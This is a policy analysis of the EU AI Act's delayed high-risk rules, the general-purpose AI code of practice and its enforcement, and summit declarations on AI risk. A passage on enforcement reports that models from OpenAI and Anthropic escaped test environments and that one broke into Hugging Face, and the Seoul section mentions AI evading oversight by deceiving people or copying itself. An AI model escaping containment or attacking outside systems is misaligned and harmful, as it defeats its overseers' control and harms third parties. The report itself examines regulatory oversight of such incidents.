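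Negotiators moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and into the EU's separate law on machines, which the Commission's own proposal had left unchanged. The Commission must now add matching safety requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Parliament and Council also rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission had wanted to shift the duty to train staff entirely from companies to governments. It had also wanted to stop requiring companies to list systems in a public register if the systems fall in a high-risk area but their makers consider them harmless. The final law keeps this requirement but shortens the entry. The Commission had proposed six extra months for marking AI-generated content, and the legislators allowed four.

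The legislators also added the new ban. It covers "nudification" apps, which produce realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for either purpose, or if it sells one that lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result. Users break it only if they use a system to make such material.

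The amendment left the earlier bans in place, and most transparency duties began on time. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the delay for marking content does not apply to the rules on chatbots or deepfakes. The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The Commission enforces the rules for these models itself, so enforcement did not depend on 27 governments appointing supervisors.

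### Late standards and late guidance

The European Parliament and Council said in the amendment that they changed the dates mainly because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time. They concluded that keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs more than was justified.

Missing standards are a particular problem for product manufacturers. Safety law lets some of them certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer keeps that option only if it also follows standards, or substitutes issued by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise, it has to use an outside tester. A state needs a notifying authority before it can approve new testers under the Act. Many states had not named one, so they could not approve new testers when the missing standards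 made more manufacturers need them.

The standards bodies are not solely to blame for the missing standards. In an open letter published by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, 31 civil-society organisations argued that industry had largely caused the delay and had then called on the EU to "stop the clock". The organisations opposed postponement, and turning broad legal requirements into technical tests would probably have been slow anyway. But they made a fair point that the Commission should have taken other measures instead of letting industry set the agenda, since the Act allows it to issue common specifications in place of missing standards.

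The Commission was asking for more time partly because it was also behind with its own work. Its proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines that the Commission was still preparing less than nine months before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply, including guidance on which systems count as high-risk and how to meet the requirements.

The same problem could recur under the new timetable. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with product-safety law. Its guidance on how companies should monitor systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone rules apply.

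### How many states missed the deadline for naming authorities

In a letter sent before August 2025, the European Commission reminded governments to report their authorities, including the staff and money these would have, by their own deadline. A week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). In a September statement, the Irish government said that it had designated 15 authorities and that Ireland was one of the few states fully ready to enforce the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*).

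At least 21 of the 27 states missed the deadline. This count is based on a state-by-state tracker that the Future of Life Institute updated on 17 June 2026. By then, nine states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had named one kind or had draft laws or announced plans, and six had named none, so 18 states were still late after ten months. Three of the nine finished only after the deadline: Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026. The true total may be higher, because the tracker does not date every appointment by the other six of those nine, which include Ireland.

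The late states included Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies. Germany's cabinet had approved a bill in February 2026, but it still had to pass both houses of parliament, and France had only a proposal. Marcelin found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states.

Part of the reason was probably that many governments need a new law to give these authorities their powers and set fines, and have to decide which ministry or agency will be in charge. By June 2026, all 27 states had completed the simpler task of identifying the bodies that protect fundamental rights, although the tracker does not show how many did so by the November 2024 deadline.

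The civil-society organisations argue instead that governments hesitated because they feared wasting effort on rules that the EU might delay or rewrite. The missing authorities then became an argument for delay, which the letter calls a "vicious cycle". This is plausible for the autumn of 2025, when talk of a postponement was widespread, but it explains less about the year before the deadline.

### What the Commission did about the late states

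The European Commission can take a state to court for breaking EU law. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. If the Commission finds the reply unsatisfactory, it can issue a "reasoned opinion", and then refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* warned that the Commission "may launch" this procedure against states that missed the August 2025 deadline.

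The Commission does not appear to have announced any such case by late April 2026, when the negotiators were close to a deal, though it may have done so since. When it proposed the amendment in November 2025, it cited the missing authorities as a reason to give companies more time.

The European Commission has also pursued states for failing to appoint authorities under other laws. Agence Europe reported that it opened cases against 18 states that had appointed no authority to carry out the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. It also sent reasoned opinions to Bulgaria and Austria under the EU's methane rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU challenges 16 Member States over stalled energy charter withdrawals*.

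Such cases can take a long time to begin. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reported that the Commission sent letters that month to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland because they had not properly named authorities under the law against deforestation, almost three years after the deadline of 30 December 2023. At the same pace, the first letters about the AI Act would go out in June 2028, more than six months after the new start date for stand-alone systems.

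The Commission's slowness matters more here than any difficulty in checking compliance. A government that names no authority is almost certain to be caught, because the Commission publishes the list of authorities. In the condition for when breaking a commitment benefits a government, p is therefore close to 1. But c is small if the first consequence is a letter that arrives years later, and a government that would have to settle a dispute between ministries to comply may prefer to wait.

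### Pressure from companies and from the United States

Companies lobbied hard for the delay. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* describes "intense lobbying" against the date for the high-risk rules. The headline of the Reuters report *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) linked the proposal to "Big Tech pushback".

The effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from that of the practical problems, since a company could want weaker rules and also have no standards to follow. Late standards can explain a later start date, but not why the EU weakened the duty to train staff or narrowed the definition of a safety component. Those changes fit the Commission's wider programme of cutting regulation to make Europe more competitive, and companies had asked for simpler rules in its consultations. The Commission estimated that its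 proposal would save €297 million to €433 million.

The European Commission published no full impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare. Yet the Parliament found an alternative to the conditional start date, and the EU adopted it.

The evidence that the US government influenced this amendment is weaker. The Trump administration opposed strict European rules, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive AI regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025. Many of the companies that wanted a delay were also American. But neither the Commission's proposal nor the final law mentions pressure from Washington, though they probably wouldn't mention it even if it had been decisive. Delays in preparing standards, guidance and authorities were reason enough to consider postponement, even without US pressure.

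### Whether the delay was justified

Supporters of the delay argue that a company can't easily prove it complies with the rules when the standards are missing, the guidance is unfinished and nobody has approved the testers. They say that if the rules had applied anyway, careful companies might have held back useful products while less careful ones ignored the law, knowing that many countries had no authority to fine them. White & Case welcomed the deal in *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026) because it gave businesses clarity and more time to study the standards and guidelines.

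The case for delay is stronger for products than for stand-alone systems, apart from biometrics, yet the EU gave stand-alone systems the longer extension. Harmonised standards make it easier to show compliance, but companies may use other means, and among stand-alone systems only certain biometric ones need an outside tester. The maker of a recruitment tool could therefore have examined its data, written its documentation and arranged human oversight by August 2026, though at a higher cost and with less certainty that regulators would agree. Products depend much more on testers and standards, but their rules were not due until August 2027.

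The delay also means that people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly must wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protections, and longer still if the system keeps its exemption. The 31 organisations stressed in their letter that marginalised groups would suffer most from weak enforcement. They also claimed that nobody could enforce the rules on general-purpose models without national authorities, which is wrong because the Commission enforces those rules itself.

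Companies that prepared on time lost part of their advantage because they paid for the work while rivals waited. The work is still useful, since most of the requirements remain. Relying on the political deal instead was risky, because the August date remained law until 27 July and legislators might not have finished in time. Testing firms that had hired staff to certify AI systems also have to wait longer for customers. Their trade association, the TIC Council, had issued a statement titled *Let the Clock Run*, which the 31 organisations cited. Both the council, which wanted to keep the dates, and the companies that wanted a delay had a commercial interest in the outcome.

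The most serious effect of the postponement may be to weaken the next deadline. Suppose that preparing on time costs a company 8, and that being unprepared when the rules apply costs it 20. If the company is sure the date will hold, it prepares. If it thinks there is a 70% chance of another postponement, waiting costs it only 6 on average (0.3 × 20), so it waits. If many companies do the same, few will be ready in December 2027, and legislators will again hear that the rules are unworkable. National governments have a similar incentive to wait.

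Some postponement was reasonable by November 2025, because the tools that companies had been promised did not exist. But the EU could have paired it with legal action against the late states, kept the old date for systems that need no outside tester, or ended the exemption for systems launched after August 2026. Any of these would have given companies time while attaching greater consequences to lateness.

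### Which parts were renegotiation and which were non-compliance

Postponing the high-risk rules was renegotiation rather than non-compliance, because the Commission proposed the change and the Parliament and Council adopted it through the procedure the EU's treaties set for such laws. That procedure doesn't require every government to agree, but every member state accepted it when it joined. Companies that had not prepared broke no rule, because the postponement came before the high-risk duties took effect.

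The states that named no authorities were in breach, because they had a clear duty to name them by a fixed date, and the amendment neither moved that date nor excused them. A state that still has no authority in December 2026 has been in breach for 16 months, the same length as the extension the EU gave to makers of stand-alone systems.

The regulatory sandboxes show how similar renegotiation and non-compliance can look from outside. States had until 2 August 2026 to set up their sandboxes, but six days before that date, the amendment extended the deadline by a year. A state without a sandbox on 2 August had therefore broken no rule, though it would have been in breach if the legislators had needed another week.

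The Commission's late guidance is harder to classify. Where the Act set no deadline for a document, the Commission broke no explicit duty by finishing it late, but companies needed it in time to prepare. The standards bodies are not parties to the Act. They were late delivering work that the EU had requested, and the EU was responsible for having a substitute ready.

Although the amendment was lawful, the governments that approved it had a conflict of interest. At least 21 of the 27 had missed their own deadline, and the amendment cites late national authorities as a reason for delay. Under Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot invoke impossibility to escape a duty if its own breach made the duty impossible. That bar does not apply when the parties agree to change the rules, so states that had helped make the timetable unworkable could take part in changing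 it.

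## The EU code of practice: partial signing and the start of enforcement

The amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk rules did not change the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that fail to meet them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts published on 10 July 2025. Most of the large Western developers signed the whole code, but xAI signed only one chapter and Meta refused to sign.

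### How a voluntary code became proof of compliance

The AI Act describes the duties only broadly. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. Developers of these models must assess and reduce those risks and keep the models secure. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), the extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

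Harmonised standards would normally turn such duties into concrete steps, but none existed. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code fills this gap until they do. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, confirmed that the code was adequate, so signatories could use it as evidence that they met Articles 53 and 55. Makers of high-risk systems also lacked standards but had no such substitute. Still, developers of general-purpose models received the code only 23 days before their duties began.

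The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for departing from the code itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), however, enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code, so a signatory that ignores part of the code can still expect questions about its legal duties.

### What the three chapters require

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out three chapters, each with its own authors and covering different duties. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy. Both are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose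 AI Models* (2025) names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as one of the working-group chairs.

The Safety and Security chapter requires a company to write a framework that describes, at a high level, how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, including steps it has planned but not yet taken (quoted in METR, 2025). Companies that had already written a safety framework for the Seoul pledge could build on it.

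Before releasing each model, the company must also give a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the company explains how it assessed the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. The AI Office can then compare what the company says it does in general with what it did for that release.

The third requirement is to report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must watch the media, research papers and incident databases for these, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. A company has 2 to 15 days to report an incident to the authorities, depending on its severity. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover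 the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and what the company has done to correct it.

Unlike the Seoul pledge, the code gives a regulator documents to check, although the public may never see most of them.

### Who signed, who signed in part and who refused

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's current list has 21 full signatories. Accexible, the first company on an earlier version, is no longer listed. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the list does not show whether Accexible did so. All the large developers that Euronews named are still listed.

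Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul pledge have signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Some of the other twelve may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU, in which case the duties that the code helps companies meet don't apply to them.

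xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that the Act and the code contained a portion that promotes AI safety, but that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI therefore accepted the chapter that applies to the fewest companies and declined the two that apply to every developer.

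Meta refused to sign any of the code in July 2025. In a statement reproduced by Mondaq, it argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Meta also said it shared the concern of more than 40 large European companies, which had called for a pause, that the rules would throttle frontier AI development in Europe. If the code goes beyond the Act, that is a good reason to comply by other means, which the Act allows. Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason, because a company that refuses the code knows even less about what the Commission will accept.

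### What partial signing costs

Companies can choose among the chapters because their legal duties apply whether or not they sign. xAI must still be transparent about its models and have a copyright policy, and Meta must still assess and reduce systemic risks if its models carry them. By not signing, they gave up only the easiest way to prove compliance. By contrast, a company that refused to sign the Seoul pledge took on no duty under it.

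A company that does not adhere to the code must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the code. The code is therefore likely to be the benchmark even for Meta. The AI Office may also send non-signatories more requests for information and model access, because it will know less about how they work.

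*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission does put some pressure on companies, because those that refuse to sign face more work. But it published the consequences of refusing in advance, and they are mild compared with the export controls that the US government imposed on Anthropic without warning.

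Companies that signed the code have still faced scrutiny. The recipients of the Commission's first formal requests for information included OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories.

Signatories can also refuse later changes. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A company that declines would not be breaking its commitment, but it would have to prove its compliance in some other way.

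### The year without fines

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had to obey the rules, but the Commission could not enforce them. It relied instead on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers gave the AI Office information and discussed with it how to assess and reduce risks better. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues remain its first choice, and it may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

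Companies also had leeway on timing. The Commission promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not fully implemented them immediately after signing. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

A company that delayed therefore risked little at first beyond its reputation and its relations with the AI Office. The grace period was practical because developers had only just received the code and the AI Office was still preparing to enforce the Act.

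### What the Commission can now do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how evaluations and cases work. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this access may go beyond what the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. On paper, this is more access than embedded evaluators have had at Anthropic and OpenAI.

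The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, after checking their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential whistleblower tool that people who work with AI developers can use to report violations.

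These powers raise the chance of detecting a breach only if the AI Office has enough skilled people to use them. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain, in a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

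Before it can fine a company, the Commission must open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

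### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for every company with turnover above €500 million.

Meta reported revenue of about $164.5 billion for 2024. On that figure, its maximum fine would be

0.03 × $164.5 billion ≈ $4.9 billion

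A real fine would depend on more recent turnover, so this figure shows only the scale. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the €15 million limit would equal three-quarters of its annual sales. Both figures are far above the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

The Commission need not impose a fine near the maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large online platforms. The fine was well under 1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company. If Meta saw a 20% chance of a $500 million fine for some breach, its expected loss would be $100 million, or about 0.06% of its 2024 revenue. A company might accept that loss to release a model several months earlier. An order to withdraw the model could deter the company more, because it would lose the European sales that made the early release worthwhile.

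### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers concerns the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Models from both companies had got out of test environments, and OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face.

On 31 July, two days before the new powers began, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (roughly, "EU supervision of AI enters the stage of real enforcement"; 高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and had not told Parliament. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies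 met the code's reporting deadlines, because neither their reports nor the dates are public.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten had received questions about safety and about twenty about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (roughly, "The European Union wants to tighten supervision of artificial intelligence").

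The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Replying to the formal requests is riskier for a company because, according to Mondaq, the Commission can fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

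On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, though the decision might slip to January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the Commission had asked in October for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing both companies' replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission's position had not changed.

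In July, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Cases opened in December or January would fall within that period, which would suit those who wanted early enforcement.

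Enforcement could also provoke American retaliation against the EU. After the Google fine, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If companies expect the Commission to hold back for fear of retaliation, a maximum fine of billions will deter them less.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 2(8) of the Act partly supports them, because it excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion is sensible because developers need to test dangerous abilities in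 a laboratory to know what safeguards a product requires.

A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply while a model is being tested, but does once the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. The weakness of this view is that the Commission would have to show an effect on the EU market, which may explain its question about EU-based organisations.

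Bloomberg's sources argued more broadly that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some of the Act's duties do begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to anything before a sale. But a court could accept this duty to notify without accepting a duty to run tests safely.

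The exception for real-world testing may help the Commission less than it seems to. A model that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but the developer could answer that it had planned a laboratory test and lost control of it. That answer would be awkward for a company with a duty to reduce the risk of losing control. The exclusion does not cover research on a model that the developer has already put on the market, so it also matters which models were tested.

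The Commission has the better argument if the breaches harmed someone in the EU or involved models already on sale there. Otherwise the lawyers' objection is serious. If a court agreed with the lawyers, a signatory that didn't follow the code during testing could break its voluntary commitment without breaching the law.

### Whether companies changed their conduct

There is little public evidence that signatories changed their conduct as enforcement approached. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement powers began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to be ready for enforcement, but an outline of existing work does not show that OpenAI changed any of it.

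xAI provides somewhat better evidence, since it adopted the code's vocabulary and made a firmer promise when it rewrote its framework in June 2026. But California's SB 53 also applied by then, so the EU was not the only possible reason for the change.

Mistral AI signed the whole code but still had not published a full framework in mid-2026, though it may have given one to the AI Office privately.

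The Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it, but it has published little that would let outsiders check. About a year after signing, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. The escapes do not prove that the companies ignored the code, since a developer can take precautions and still have an accident.

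Inaction is clearer under the transparency rules. According to Mondaq, the companies that received the copyright requests had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. A year of duties without fines was evidently not enough to get them to do either. Some may still have been within the law, because companies that offer only models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

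## Summit declarations and the Council of Europe treaty on AI

Summit declarations have no legal force and no regulator, so a government that neglects a promise made in one risks much less than a company that faces a fine for breaking the EU's AI Act. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries planned to work out shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the next summit, in Paris. Neither the Paris statement of February 2025 nor the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 contains such thresholds. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI would be binding, but only one of its 21 signatories has ratified it, and it is not in force.

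### What governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul

The 28 governments that signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023 promised little more than to keep working together on the science of AI risk. According to *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK Parliament written statement from the technology department, countries at the summit also committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led testing and safety research. Much of this happened. Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and several other countries founded their own. Yoshua Bengio's team completed an interim version of its scientific report in time for the Seoul summit.

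Ministers were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks by meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also do so by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

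Setting a threshold for a danger is harder than naming the danger. A threshold for biological weapons, for instance, would have to specify how much help to an attacker counts as severe and which tests measure that help, so that two governments examining the same model would reach the same conclusion. The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify such thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Read strictly, this wording committed them to work towards proposals but did not commit any government to adopt them.

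The British government described the result in stronger terms than those the ministers had signed. In a press release issued the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, it said that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

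The ministers' statement also named no lead government or working group for the thresholds and set no interim deadline before the summit. The final version of Bengio's scientific report was due by the same summit, but it had a chair and a team of authors, who published it in January 2025.

### What became of the thresholds

Before the Paris summit, the think tank Centre for Future Generations published *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. The paper used the Seoul promise as an example of a challenge that governments agreed was important but had not yet dealt with or coordinated on.

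France, the host, had other priorities, and the statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) is mostly about wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and projects in the public interest. Its signatories commended the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". On safety, they promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information and working on transparency. They did not mention thresholds, weapons or the loss of human control. Of the 27 countries that had planned the thresholds at Seoul, 21 signed the statement, including France.

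The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi did not restore the thresholds. It contains neither "safety" nor "risk", and uses "voluntary" ten times. Its passage on secure AI recognises the importance of security, industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks". It also welcomes the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary, shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration included no concrete commitments. All of the 27 Seoul countries except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the declaration.

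| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China | What the text contains on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 governments | Signed | Signed | Signed | A promise to build a shared scientific understanding |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | A plan to identify thresholds, with proposals before Paris |
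| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | A reference to earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Signed | Signed | Signed | Nothing specific |

Governments may have drafted proposals in private, but they included none in either declaration and did not set a new date. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does not substitute for a threshold for severe risks, because a model above it may or may not be dangerous. Most of the severe-risk thresholds in use are still ones that individual companies write for themselves.

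### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson explaining why Britain had not signed the Paris statement. Britain agreed with much of it but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated this almost word for word in a letter five months later. Both the spokesperson and Twycross pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

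Britain's explanation for not signing fits the Paris statement, which contains almost nothing on national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The government could have found the statement too weak without disagreeing with anything in it, but it could also have signed and asked for more. The explanation is harder to reconcile with Britain's endorsement a year later of the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on global governance and mentions security only in general terms. A wish to stay close to the US government would explain both decisions, though there is no direct evidence that this was the motive.

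The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, which wrote that the two governments had apparently refused for opposite reasons. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. His vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. He added that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

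The United States may have refused to sign the Paris text because of two passages. In one, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance under the United Nations. In the other, they said they wanted to avoid concentration in a market that American companies lead. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed, has neither passage and refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty". Dislike of safety rules can't fully explain the refusal, because the Paris text hardly contained any. China's presence among the Paris signatories is also a less likely reason. Vance did warn in Paris that cheap technology from authoritarian states could chain a country to "an authoritarian master", as DW reported, but the United States endorsed the New Delhi text even though China did too.

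The American endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration shows little change in policy, because the declaration imposed no obligations on the United States. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

### How the network of safety institutes changed

The thresholds disappeared from the declarations, but some of the technical work that thresholds would need continued in a network of government testing bodies. The network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued at the AI Seoul Summit, the day before the ministers' statement. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024.

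In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) pledged to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to reduce them. Members planned to share research, run joint tests and develop common ways of interpreting the results. They also wanted to include countries from every region. They did not commit to working on the Seoul thresholds, although common tests would be the natural starting point for that work.

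In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It said the network's purpose was to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do, and linked that work to public trust and the adoption of AI. It did not mention reducing risks. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the announcement listed the same ten members as before, including the United States.

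The network changed its name after two of its members had dropped the word "safety" from theirs. Britain had renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members may have dropped the word from the network's name to keep the Trump administration in it, although none has said so.

Much of the testing work survived. The network later met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The document could help governments compare their results, but ministers still have to decide how much danger is too much, because measurement does not settle that question.

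The change was a renegotiation because the members confirmed it together and none of them left. The original mission statement set out plans and intentions, so the members had few firm duties to give up. Ten governments that cooperate on tests under a neutral name may well achieve more than eight or nine that keep the old name and lose the United States.

### A dropped task and a refused signature

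The United States and Britain did not break a commitment by declining to sign in Paris. China had not broken one at Seoul either, when its representatives took part in the talks on safety but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The abandoned thresholds come closer to non-compliance, and they involve all 27 countries, including the 21 that signed in Paris. France and India signed the Seoul plan and then hosted the next two summits, but did not return to it in either declaration. It would still be hard to prove that any of the 27 failed to comply. A government that "plans" to collaborate with "the ambition" of developing proposals could say that it held a few meetings and they produced no proposals. It could also blame the other 26, since the statement did not divide the work among them.

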